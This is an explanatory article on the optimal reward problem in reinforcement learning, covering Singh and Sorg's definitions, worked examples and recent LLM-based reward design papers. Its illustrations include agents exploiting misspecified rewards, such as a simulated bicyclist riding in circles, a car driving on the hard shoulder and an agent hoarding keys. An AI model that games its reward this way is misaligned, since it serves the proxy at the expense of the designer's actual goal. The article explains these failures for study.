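# The optimal reward problem: choosing the reward under which a learning agent best serves its designer

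## Why might a designer give a learning agent a reward that differs from the designer's own goal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine, called an agent, can learn to act well by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The designer decides which events earn reward and how much, and usually rewards exactly what he or she wants. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads a particular agent to the best results by the designer's own measure. That reward can differ greatly from the designer's goal because of how agents learn and plan.

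### Agents, environments and rewards

In a robot vacuum cleaner, the agent is the program that decides what the robot does next. The environment is everything the program interacts with, including the rooms, the furniture, the crumbs, and the robot's own wheels and battery. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from the sensors and picks an action, such as moving one tile in any of four directions, applying a burst of suction, or docking to recharge. The state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, which here means the robot's position, its charge and the location of the dirt. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. The agent's history is the full sequence of observations and actions over its life.

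A problem is a Markov decision process if the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. An agent that senses the whole state of such a process needs no memory to act well. A real robot can rarely sense the whole state, since its sensors do not reach into the next room, for example. This limitation, called partial observability, forces the agent to rely on its history or on some summary of it.

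Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each dirty tile it cleans and 0 at every other step. Its cumulative reward is the sum of these numbers. Many learning methods use a discounted sum, in which a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, for some discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts as about 0.37. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. A value function gives this value for every state. The robot earns nothing for being in the kitchen doorway, but the doorway has a high value if the kitchen floor is always full of crumbs.

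### How an agent learns and plans

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates such values from experience. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each time it takes an action, receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, it revises one entry:

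Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the new state.

Suppose every entry starts at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The first time the robot runs its suction on a dirty kitchen tile, the entry for that action rises from 0 to 0.1. The next time it moves from the doorway onto that tile while crumbs lie there, it earns no reward, but the best entry of the new state is now 0.1, so the entry for the move rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.0099. The reward for cleaning has now raised the entry one step earlier, but by much less. It takes many visits before the highest entries at the far end of the flat are those for moves toward the kitchen. In a Markov decision process, Q-learning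 reaches the best policy in the limit if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably, but an agent with a short life may never get near that limit.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would settle on the first patch of dirt it found. To make it try other actions, designers commonly have it act at random with a small probability ε, often 0.1, and take the action with the highest estimate the rest of the time.

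The starting values of the table matter too. If every entry starts at 0 and an ordinary step gives the robot a reward of −0.01, any action that leads only to ordinary steps soon has a negative entry. Untried actions then look better, so the agent tries them in turn, even if ε is 0. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a journal article on the optimal reward framework, use this effect to explain why some of their agents learned better from rewards that were slightly negative most of the time. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, quantifies the effect: adding a constant c to every reward shifts discounted values by c/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 from every reward lowers these values by 1. Over lives of equal length, such a shift changes what the agent tries first but not which of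 two lives has the higher total reward.

Other agents plan. They learn a model of the environment and use it to look ahead. In the planning agents of Sorg's thesis, the model is a set of counts: the estimated probability p̂(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from s to s′ is the number of times it has done so, divided by the number of times the agent has taken a in s. The agent then scores its options to a depth of H steps:

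Q_H(s, a) = Σ_s′ p̂(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max_b Q_(H−1)(s′, b) ], with Q_0 = 0

The last condition means that the agent ignores any reward after step H. At depth 1, it considers only the next reward. At depth 5, a robot ten steps from the nearest crumb gives every action a score of zero and chooses at random, even if its model of the flat is perfect. Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, since with six actions there are about 60 million different sequences of ten.

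### One reward, two jobs

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward, here the count of clean tiles, has two uses. The designer adds it up at the end of the month to judge the robot. During the month, it also enters the robot's update rule or look-ahead at each step and shapes what the robot does. Sorg starts by observing that the field's standard definition combines these uses and so assumes that the agent's goal and the designer's should be the same.

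Evaluating an agent and guiding it place different demands on a reward. To evaluate the agent, the designer needs a measure that ranks complete histories, and the timing and size of individual rewards don't matter as long as the better history gets the higher total. Those details do matter for guidance, because the agent has to learn a policy from the rewards with the steps and computation it has. For example, subtracting 0.01 from the robot's reward at each step doesn't change the ranking of histories of equal length, but it does change how the robot explores the flat.

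Learning algorithms don't require the agent's reward to match the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who first posed the optimal reward problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that the theory allows rewards from any source and requires only that they be bounded. Engineers already separate the two in practice. They often train Q-learning agents on discounted reward, because the method needs a discount to converge in many environments, and then judge the result by the undiscounted sum.

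Sorg uses a chess program to illustrate deliberately separating the reward from the designer's goal. The designer wants the program to win as many games as possible, so the most direct choice is to reward wins and penalize losses. This reward is accurate but very sparse. A planner that looks a few moves ahead will reach neither a win nor a loss from most positions, so it has no basis for preferring one move to another. A learner receives the reward or penalty only once per game and has to assign credit for it across dozens of moves. Sorg suggests that it might help to reward the program for taking the opponent's queen as well, although the designer does not care about queens. Captures come sooner than checkmates and usually make a win more likely.

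Bonuses for intermediate steps do not always lead an agent toward the designer's goal, and the standard advice is against them. A program that earns points for captures may learn to take pieces and lose games. On this view, the reward should specify what to achieve, and hints about how to achieve it belong elsewhere, for instance in the starting values of the agent's table of value estimates. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, with a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Because there was no matching penalty for travelling in the wrong direction, the agent rode in circles. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, a way of adding reward that leaves the best possible policies unchanged.

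Whether the designer should reward anything besides winning depends on how well the agent can pursue its reward. If the agent will find the very best policy for any reward, the designer should reward only winning, because a bonus cannot improve the best policy and may pull it away from the goal. If the agent will fall short whatever the reward, because its life is too short or its look-ahead too shallow, the designer should judge a reward by the play it actually produces. The designer can observe that play and count the wins, which will reveal whether a queen bonus loses games. Keeping this evaluation separate from the agent's reward makes it reasonably safe to experiment with the reward.

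The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer's measure of success is right, and asks what to reward given that measure. A separate problem arises when the measure itself is wrong because the designer has trouble expressing a goal in numbers. Sorg imagines a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arrival, but which then drives on the hard shoulder because the reward doesn't penalise that.

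### The critic inside the organism

Singh and colleagues consider the usual diagram of reinforcement learning seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. The diagram has two boxes, agent and environment, and places in the environment a "critic" that watches the agent and issues rewards. This makes reward look like a fixed fact about the world, which no one could choose. But a mouse's reward signals come from inside the mouse. Cheese is an object in the world, while the signal that brings the mouse back for more arises in its brain, for example in the dopamine system. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world beyond the skin, and an internal environment, which consists of the parts of the animal that surround its learning system, such as muscles, senses and the critic. The learning system and the internal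 environment together make up the organism.

The vacuum cleaner's reward likewise comes from its designer rather than from the flat. A sensor registers particles in the air stream, and a few lines of the designer's code turn the reading into a 1 or a 0. Even if the owner could press a button marked "good robot", treating the press as a reward would, on Sorg's argument, be a design decision. The reward function is then one more setting, like the learning rate or the depth of planning. The learning system cannot alter it, though it can alter the table of values.

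Psychologists draw a related distinction between primary rewards, which work on an animal from birth, and secondary rewards, which become rewarding because the animal learns that they predict primary ones. In a reinforcement learning agent, the reward function supplies the primary rewards and the learned values act as the secondary ones. For example, the robot learns to favour the kitchen doorway because crumbs lie beyond it. The designer chooses only the primary rewards, and the agent learns the secondary ones for the particular flat it is in.

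### Where the idea came from

One source of the idea is the study of rationality under limited resources. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that artificial intelligence had taken an unattainable ideal as its foundation. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but working out that action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A program that eventually works out the right action is not much better, since a chess program might take 10^50 times too long to choose a move. They proposed bounded optimality instead, which requires an agent's program to do as well in its environment as any program the same machine could run. The designer therefore searches over programs rather than actions, since "it is over programs that designers have control." The optimal reward problem narrows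 this search to the reward and holds the rest of the program fixed.

Simulated evolution was a second source of this idea. The survey *Learning and evolution* explains that evolution receives one number per individual, its count of offspring, while the individual receives a lifelong stream of sensations that indicates only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn that stream into reinforcement signals that the individual generates for itself, and the survey cites David Ackley and Michael Littman's 1991 simulations as an example. Singh and colleagues consider that work close to their own aims, except that it evolved secondary rewards directly and had no general theory of what makes a reward good. Economists have applied similar reasoning to people. Sorg cites Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked in 2006 why people still fear a snake after being told that it is harmless.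 They answered that people are poor at telling snakes apart and may die if they guess wrong, so fearing all snakes serves them better than a more accurate fear would.

The third source is research on intrinsic motivation, the tendency to do something for its own sake. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. The leading theory of the time, Clark Hull's, traced all motivation to bodily needs such as hunger and pain, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. Singh and colleagues review the evidence against this theory in their journal article. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. The appeal of exploration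 also persists, whereas a learned association fades unless the animal occasionally meets the original reward again. The most likely explanation is that natural selection made exploration a primary reward because it helped animals survive and reproduce over many generations.

Computer scientists had meanwhile begun to build such rewards into machines. In 1990 Richard Sutton gave an agent in a changing environment a bonus for actions it had not tried recently. From 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber rewarded agents for reducing the errors in their own models of the world, as a form of artificial curiosity. Many of these additions improved performance on some task. In Sorg's assessment, however, the work did not clearly separate the agent's goals from the designer's, and so lacked a common standard for comparing one added reward with another.

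In 2009, Singh and colleagues defined the best reward function in evolutionary terms. A fitness function scores the agent's whole history, and the best reward function is the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it may meet. Under this definition, food, water or the opening of a box is worth rewarding only if agents that find it rewarding end up fitter. Two years later, Sorg applied the same idea to engineering, replacing natural selection with a human designer and fitness with the designer's own score.

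## What exactly does the optimal reward problem state?

Singh and colleagues wrote their definition of the best reward function as a formula in their 2010 journal article. With e for the environment, it reads:

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)], where e ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩

In the formula, an environment e is first drawn at random from the distribution P. The agent A then lives its whole life in e, learning from the reward function r and producing a history h. The fitness function F assigns this history a number. E[F(h)] is the average of that number over all possible environments and lives, and r* is the reward function in the set R that makes this average highest. The average depends on r, so we can write it as J(r) and call it the expected fitness of r.

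### The parts of the definition

The agent A is everything about the learner except its reward: the learning or planning algorithm, the way it represents states, its memory, and settings such as the learning rate. The definition requires only that the agent use a reward function to drive its search for good behaviour. The discount factor is also part of the agent, not part of fitness.

Strictly speaking, a robot with a different learning rate is a different agent and may have a different optimal reward. Singh and colleagues were less strict in their experiments: they ran each reward function with several combinations of learning rate and exploration rate and scored it by the average from its best combination.

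The distribution P may cover finitely or infinitely many environments, as long as time passes in discrete steps. When Singh and colleagues first stated the problem in 2009, they allowed only Markov decision processes, but they expected this restriction to be easy to lift, and the 2010 version lifts it. One of the 2010 experiments takes place on a grid of 36 squares with food boxes in two of its four corners, and P makes the six possible arrangements equally likely. The boxes stay in place throughout an agent's life, so the agent can learn where they are, but the designer has to choose one reward for all six arrangements. Singh and colleagues expected the optimal reward to reflect what all the environments have in common, and the agent's learned values to reflect the particulars of the one it lives in.

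The fitness function F can take any form, and it also covers what the agent does before it has learned anything. In the box experiment, F is the number of meals, but it could also be the time of the first meal, or 0 for any life in which the robot falls down the stairs and 1 for every other life.

The reward space R is the set of reward functions the designer may choose from. In the 2009 version, a reward function assigns a number to the agent's current state. In the 2010 version, it may depend on features of the whole history, so it can reward the first visit to a room but not the second. The set of all such functions is usually too large to search, as Sorg points out, so designers work with a restricted set. For the box experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which depended on whether the agent was hungry and which boxes were open, but not on the agent's location.

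The agent's architecture must be able to represent the rewards in R, and R must contain a fitness-based reward r_F, whose sum over a lifetime equals the fitness of that lifetime. If fitness is the number of crumbs, r_F gives 1 for each crumb and 0 otherwise. When a life has a known last step and rewards can depend on the whole history, a fitness-based reward always exists, because the designer can set the reward to 0 until the last step and to F(h) at that step, though such a reward would give a learner very little guidance. When rewards can depend only on the current state, r_F may not exist. Suppose that fitness is the number of different rooms the robot has visited. A reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot add up to this number, since it gives as much for the tenth visit to the kitchen as for the first.

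In their experiments, Singh and colleagues use the term "fitness-based" more broadly, for any reward that gives some number c for a meal and some lower number d at every other step. Over a life of T steps with n meals, this adds up to dT + (c − d)n, so among lives of equal length, those with more meals get a higher total. They compare the optimal reward with the best reward of this kind, which is a harder test than comparing it with the plain reward of 1 and 0, because the choice of d affects how well the agent explores.

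The condition on R can fail in practice because, as Sorg notes, a designer may care about features of the environment that the agent cannot observe. For example, a householder might judge the vacuum cleaner by how the carpet looks, while the robot senses only the particles in its air stream. In that case, no reward computed from the robot's observations adds up to the householder's measure.

### The guarantee

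The problem's only general guarantee is that an optimal reward never does worse than the fitness-based reward, J(r*) ≥ J(r_F), which holds because R must contain r_F.

By the definition of r*, J(r*) ≥ J(r) for every r in R. Since r_F is in R, J(r*) ≥ J(r_F).

This proof holds regardless of how the agent learns, what the environments are like or whether the agent discounts its rewards in the same way as the designer. Because it is so general, it shows only that the gain, J(r*) − J(r_F), is not negative. The gain is zero if r_F is already the best reward in R, as it always is when R contains only r_F.

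The guarantee also holds only on average. An optimal reward may do worse than r_F in some of the environments that P covers, if it makes up for this in the others. Even in an environment where it does better on average, a particular agent may do badly by chance during its lifetime.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the true maximum of J, which designers can rarely compute. Singh and colleagues estimated J(r) by sampling environments, simulating one life in each and averaging the fitness. With a finite sample, the reward with the highest estimate may owe it to chance, and its true expected fitness may be below that of r_F. They say they were looking for rewards with an advantage over others, not for absolute optimality. Such partial searches still have a weaker guarantee. If the estimates are accurate, a designer who tries r_F along with a few other rewards and keeps the best does no worse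 than with r_F alone.

### One environment or many

Sorg's thesis of 2011 states the problem for a designer who builds an agent for a single environment M. He also splits the designer's measure into two parts. An objective reward gives a number at each step, and an accumulation function combines these numbers into an objective return, for example by adding, averaging or discounting them. With F for the objective return, his version reads:

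r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

The distribution P has disappeared, but Sorg observes that nothing is lost, because one environment can begin with a coin toss that decides which of several environments the agent is in. The argument is easy to spell out. Suppose that P gives probability p_i to environment e_i. Build a single environment M that draws a number i with probability p_i before the first step, keeps it hidden from the agent, and behaves exactly like e_i from then on. The probability that an agent with reward r produces the history h in M is then

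Pr_M(h | r) = Σ_i p_i Pr_i(h | r)

where Pr_i is the probability of that history in e_i. Multiplying both sides by F(h) and adding up over all histories gives

J_M(r) = Σ_i p_i J_i(r)

The right-hand side is the expected fitness of r under P. Every reward function therefore has the same expected fitness in both versions, so the same rewards are optimal. Conversely, a single environment M can be treated as a distribution that gives M probability 1.

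Each e_i may be a Markov decision process, but M generally is not, because what happens next also depends on the hidden toss, and the agent's history holds clues about its outcome. Suppose a robot always starts in the same hallway, and the kitchen is on the left in one flat and on the right in the other. If the robot has already turned left and found a bathroom, it has reason to turn right the next time, although the hallway looks the same. The 2024 paper *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* makes the same point about hidden factors in general, that they break the Markov property even if they never change during the interaction. Sorg's version allows for this because he defines an environment by the probability of each observation given the whole history so far.

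Problems with a hidden initial draw are studied as latent Markov decision processes. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) shows that with S states, A actions and M possible environments, a learner in general needs on the order of (SA)^M episodes or more to find even an approximately optimal policy. An episode there runs from one hidden draw to the next, so it corresponds to one whole life in the optimal reward problem. Treating many environments as a single one with a hidden initial draw therefore shortens the formula but doesn't make the problem easier.

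### A worked example with keys and chests

A small example illustrates the definition. An agent lives for 10 steps, with crumbs, keys and chests always within reach, and takes one of three actions at each step. Eating a crumb adds 0.1 to its fitness. Taking a key adds nothing. Opening a chest uses up a key and adds 1, but does nothing if the agent has no key. The agent starts without a key and can hold only one, so taking a key while it already holds one wastes a step. Each chest takes two steps, one to take a key and one to open the chest, and so yields 0.5 per step, compared with 0.1 for crumbs. The highest possible fitness is therefore 5, from five chests.

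The agent looks only one step ahead. It knows the immediate reward for each action and takes the action with the highest reward. The fitness-based reward r_F gives 0.1 for a crumb, 0 for a key and 1 for opening a chest. Without a key, the agent can get 0.1 for a crumb or 0 for anything else, so it eats the crumb. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never picks up a key and ends its life with ten crumbs and a fitness of 1.

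Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for taking a key when the agent holds none. Without a key, the agent takes one, because a key gives 0.5 and a crumb gives only 0.1. With a key in hand, it opens the chest, because the chest gives 1, a crumb gives 0.1 and another key gives 0. It repeats this five times and reaches a fitness of 5. No reward function can do better, so this one is optimal in any set R that contains it. Other reward functions can be optimal too, since any reward above 0.1 for taking the key would produce the same behaviour.

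The exact definition of the bonus matters, however. Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 2 for every key it takes, even if it already holds one. An agent with a key then gets 1 for opening the chest but 2 for taking another key, so it keeps taking keys until it dies.

| Reward function | What the one-step agent does | Total reward it collects | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_F | eats ten crumbs | 1 | 1 |
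| r_F plus 0.5 for a key when it holds none | takes five keys, opens five chests | 7.5 | 5 |
| r_F plus 2 for every key | takes ten keys | 20 | 0 |

The agent collects the most reward under the reward function that serves the designer worst. This can happen because the problem ranks reward functions by F alone, not by how much reward the agent collects. Singh and colleagues saw a milder form of the same failure in their box experiment. The best reward function they found gave the agent a small reward for opening boxes. Under some others, agents kept both boxes open for more of the time but ate less, because they did not take the time to eat after opening a box.

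How much the designer gains from the key bonus depends on the agent. Consider a planner that looks two steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and receives only r_F. Without a key, it scores its two sensible options as follows:

- crumb now, crumb next: 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199
- key now, chest next: 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

It takes the key. With the key in hand, it compares:

- chest now, crumb next: 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 1.099
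- crumb now, chest next: 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09

It opens the chest, and over ten steps it reaches a fitness of 5 without any bonus. The guarantee therefore holds for this agent with a gain of 0, compared with 4 for the one-step agent. The agent prefers the chest by only a narrow margin, which comes entirely from the discount. Without discounting, opening the chest and taking the crumb would both score 1.1. A planner that always broke this tie in favour of the crumb, and ignored the end of its life, would take one key, put off the chest at every step and finish with nine crumbs and a fitness of 0.9, which is less than the one-step agent gets from the same reward.

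The optimal reward also depends on how long the agent lives. If the one-step agent lives for only one step, r_F leads it to eat a crumb, for a fitness of 0.1, while the 0.5 bonus leads it to take a key that it will never use, for a fitness of 0. If R contains just these two reward functions, r_F is now the optimal one. The condition on R is useful here because a designer who had left r_F out would have only the bonus to choose.

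The environment distribution can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that a toss at the start of each life leaves all the chests empty with probability q, and that the designed reward gives 1 for opening a chest, whatever is inside. The agent with this reward opens five chests either way. Its fitness is 5 if they are full and 0 if they are empty, so its expected fitness is 5(1 − q). The agent with r_F eats crumbs in either case and has a fitness of 1. At q = 0.5, the designed reward has an expected fitness of 2.5, compared with 1 for r_F, although half of the agents that receive it have a fitness of 0. The two rewards have equal expected fitness at q = 0.8, and r_F is better above that.

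A richer reward space would help the designer here. The designer could then reward the agent for keys and for opening chests only until it has found a chest empty. An agent in the unlucky environment would take two steps to find this out and eat crumbs for the remaining eight, for a fitness of 0.8. The expected fitness is 5(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 5 − 4.2q, which stays above 1 until q reaches about 0.95. This reward depends on the agent's history. The 2010 definition allows it, but the 2009 definition allows it only if the agent's state records the empty chest.

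### How recent papers write the problem

Later papers have adopted the formula with changes, some small and some large. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) stays close to the original. It averages over tasks drawn from a distribution and over the random initial settings of the agent's neural network. It defines fitness more narrowly than the original, as the discounted sum of task rewards over the agent's whole lifetime, which consists of many episodes, or separate attempts at the task. Because the sum includes every episode, a good reward can encourage the agent to explore in early episodes so that it does better in later ones.

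Most of the papers from 2025 and 2026 deal with a different situation. In these, a large language model writes candidate reward functions as program code. A standard algorithm trains an agent, usually a simulated robot, on each candidate, and the results guide the next batch. Many of them build on a system that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, developed. These papers usually call the task the reward design problem or the reward generation problem, and a typical formula is:

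r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} F(A_M(r))

M is a single environment, A_M(r) is the policy produced by training in M with reward r, and F scores this policy, for example by its success rate. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) uses this formula for robot hands and power grids. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) use the same formula with different symbols. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) uses F(L(·; r)), where L is the learning algorithm and the dot stands for the environment and all of L's other inputs.

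Unlike the 2010 definition, which scores an agent's whole life, this formula scores only a finished policy. Li and colleagues take the best policy that appears at any point in training, so neither slow learning nor a later decline counts against a reward. The 2010 definition includes this as a special case, since a life can consist of training followed by a test, and F can be the test result alone. Ignoring performance during training is sensible for a robot that learns in simulation, where a fall wastes only computing time, but would be a poor choice for one that learns in someone's kitchen. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) measures fitness as the agent's average success rate over all of training, averaged again over two tasks, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher. Its search set also includes the usual choice, the task reward alone, because each candidate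 adds four weighted bonuses to the task reward and all the weights can be zero.

The typical formula also omits the expected value. Training involves chance, so two runs with the same reward can produce policies of very different quality, and F(A_M(r)) is not a single number. The benchmark paper *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems of this kind, restores the expected value and writes E[F(A_M(r))]. It credits the idea to the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, but its formula also refers to only one environment.

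By Sorg's argument, leaving out the environment distribution need not lose anything. If a simulator draws the robot's weight or the floor's friction at random, M itself contains a distribution. The timing of the draw matters, however. In the 2010 definition, the agent spends its entire life in one environment and can learn its particulars. In domain randomization, a common way to make trained policies more robust, the simulator draws a new environment for every episode, and a single policy has to cope with all of them. If the designer randomizes in neither way, the search may settle on a reward that works only in M. For example, if the chests in M are full, the key bonus gets a fitness of 5, and the designer can't tell from the search that it earns nothing when the chests are empty.

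Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, keep many environments. They train the agent in a small set of environments and choose the reward by the agent's average score in a larger set, about which they learn only the scores. But their formula differs from the original in another way, because it assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for whatever reward it receives. Such an agent needs no help with learning or planning, so a different reward could only make up for the differences between the two sets of environments. In practice, their program trains the agent for a fixed number of steps on each candidate reward, starting from the best policy of the previous round, and does not find the best possible policy. A candidate's score therefore depends partly on earlier rewards, whereas J(r) in the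 original depends only on r.

The condition that R contains r_F also receives little attention in these papers. Formally, R is often the space of all reward functions, which includes r_F, but a search tries only a tiny part of that space. In the standard setup of Eureka, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the language model writes 80 candidates, in five rounds of 16. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hides any reward that comes with the environment from the language model, so that it has to start from scratch. Such a search can end with a reward worse than the conventional one, and the designer will notice only by training an agent on the conventional reward too.

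Some authors have the search maximise a substitute for the designer's fitness function. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, score how well the trained policy follows an instruction in words, because a success rate cannot distinguish a humanoid robot that pushes a package gently to its target, as instructed, from one that throws it there. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a study of agents for a car-racing video game, assume that the designer cannot use F during the search at all, either because nobody can put good racing into numbers or because expert judgement costs too much. They ask a model that can interpret video to choose between pairs of trained agents, and a person comments on the winner. Cardenoso and Caarls have a language model devise the performance measure from a description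 of the task. In each case, the guarantee applies only to the substitute. Even a perfect search yields a reward that is at least as good as the alternatives by the model's judgement, but it may still be worse than r_F by the designer's own measure.

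## In what sense are there two nested problems, and does a solution always exist?

Singh and colleagues describe the optimal reward problem as two nested searches. The designer searches for a good reward function, and the agent searches for good behaviour under each one the designer tries. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, meaning that an outer choice determines an inner problem, and the value of that choice depends on the inner problem's solution. Whether a best reward function exists depends on what we assume about the agent's search.

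### Leader and follower

Economists study the same structure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, define it as follows. The leader chooses u. The follower sees u and picks v from the set of its best responses,

S(u) = argmax_v h(u, v)

where h is the follower's payoff. The leader's own payoff is H(u, v), so it has to choose u with the follower's response in mind.

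In the optimal reward problem, the leader is the designer, u is the reward function and v is the agent's policy. The follower's payoff h is the reward that the policy collects, and the leader's payoff H is the policy's expected fitness. Wei and colleagues study a harder problem for the leader, in which the followers already have their own rewards and the leader can only add payments, which it has to fund. A designer of agents writes the whole reward function, and a large reward costs the designer no more than a small one.

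In the strict reading of the problem, the agent finds an optimal policy for whatever reward it receives:

max_{r ∈ R} E[F(h) | π_r], where π_r ∈ argmax_π V(π; r)

V(π; r) is the expected total of reward r under policy π. In the reading that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2009, the inner level is what the agent does during its life, h ∼ ⟨A(r), e⟩, including its mistakes while learning. The agent still searches for good behaviour, but the definition doesn't require it to succeed. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues likewise describe a search for good policies inside a search for good reward.

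The same reward can score differently under the two readings. In the keys-and-chests example, the fitness-based reward r_F has a fitness of 5 in the strict reading, but only 1 in the 2009 reading for the agent that looks one step ahead.

### When several policies are optimal

The strict reading can be ambiguous when a reward has more than one optimal policy. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies collect the same total and are therefore optimal. The formula does not determine which one the agent follows. In the keys example, one optimal policy opens five chests, for a fitness of 5, and another takes ten keys, for a fitness of 0. The zero reward therefore has no definite expected fitness without a rule for breaking ties.

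Wei and colleagues describe two such rules. Under the optimistic rule, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic rule, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the solution is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. The zero reward scores 5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

Under the optimistic rule, the zero reward is a solution whenever R contains it, because every policy is optimal for that reward and the rule selects the one with the highest fitness. The tie-breaking rule alone then determines the policy. Wei and colleagues adopt the optimistic rule for followers who are willing to help the leader when doing so does not lower their own payoff. A program that receives no reward will not break ties in the designer's favor unless someone builds it to do so.

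In the 2009 reading, the designer needs no extra rule for ties, because the agent's program already determines how it breaks them. If the one-step agent picks at random among equally good actions, then with a reward of zero it takes each of the three actions with probability 1/3 at every step. Over ten steps it eats 3.33 crumbs on average. The probability that it holds a key starts at 0 and climbs toward 1/2, so it opens 1.42 chests on average. Its expected fitness is 0.33 + 1.42 = 1.75. For this agent, a reward of zero is therefore better than r_F, which gives it a fitness of 1.

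Some authors keep the assumption of an optimal agent but change its goal so that ties cannot occur. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, add a bonus for randomness to the follower's reward. The bonus is β times the entropy of its choice, a measure that is highest when all actions are equally likely. Exactly one policy is then optimal, and it takes action b in state s with probability

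exp((Q*(s, b) − V*(s)) / β)

where Q* and V* are the optimal values with the bonus included. This is a softmax rule: better actions are more likely, but no action ever has probability 0. With a reward of zero, such an agent chooses uniformly at random and again averages 1.75 in the keys example.

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, come close to the 2009 reading. They study agents that must also satisfy a constraint, such as a safety budget, and that may have more than one optimal policy. They therefore fix a learning algorithm and score a reward by the expected loss of the policy the algorithm returns. The expectation covers all the randomness in a training run, so each reward gets exactly one score. Unlike Singh and colleagues, they score only the returned policy, not the agent's behavior while learning it. They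 also require the algorithm to get close to an optimal policy, whereas the 2009 definition includes agents that never do.

### Why there may be no best reward

Even when every reward has a definite score, there may be no highest score. Consider an agent that makes a single choice between a good action, with a fitness of 1, and a bad one, with a fitness of 0. It chooses by softmax, so if the rewards for the two actions are r₁ and r₂, it takes the good action with probability

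p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Expected fitness equals p, which depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. If R contains all pairs of numbers, no reward in R is optimal, because the designer can always widen the gap and bring p closer to 1 without reaching it.

If the designer may use only rewards from −1 to 1, the widest gap is 2, with a reward of 1 for the good action and −1 for the bad one. The agent then takes the good action with probability 0.88. This is a true maximum, but it reflects the limit on R as much as the task. If the limit excluded the end points −1 and 1, the maximum would disappear again, since the designer could approach a gap of 2 without reaching it.

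Three conditions each guarantee that an optimal reward exists in the 2009 reading:

- R is finite, as in any search over a list of candidates.
- The agent has a finite life with finitely many observations and actions, and its history and reward function fully determine which action it prefers at each step. There are then only finitely many ways it can behave, so J takes finitely many values, and one of them is the highest. Random exploration at a fixed rate does not affect this argument.
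- A finite list of numbers describes each reward, R is bounded and includes its boundary, and expected fitness changes continuously with those numbers. The softmax agent with rewards from −1 to 1 meets this condition.

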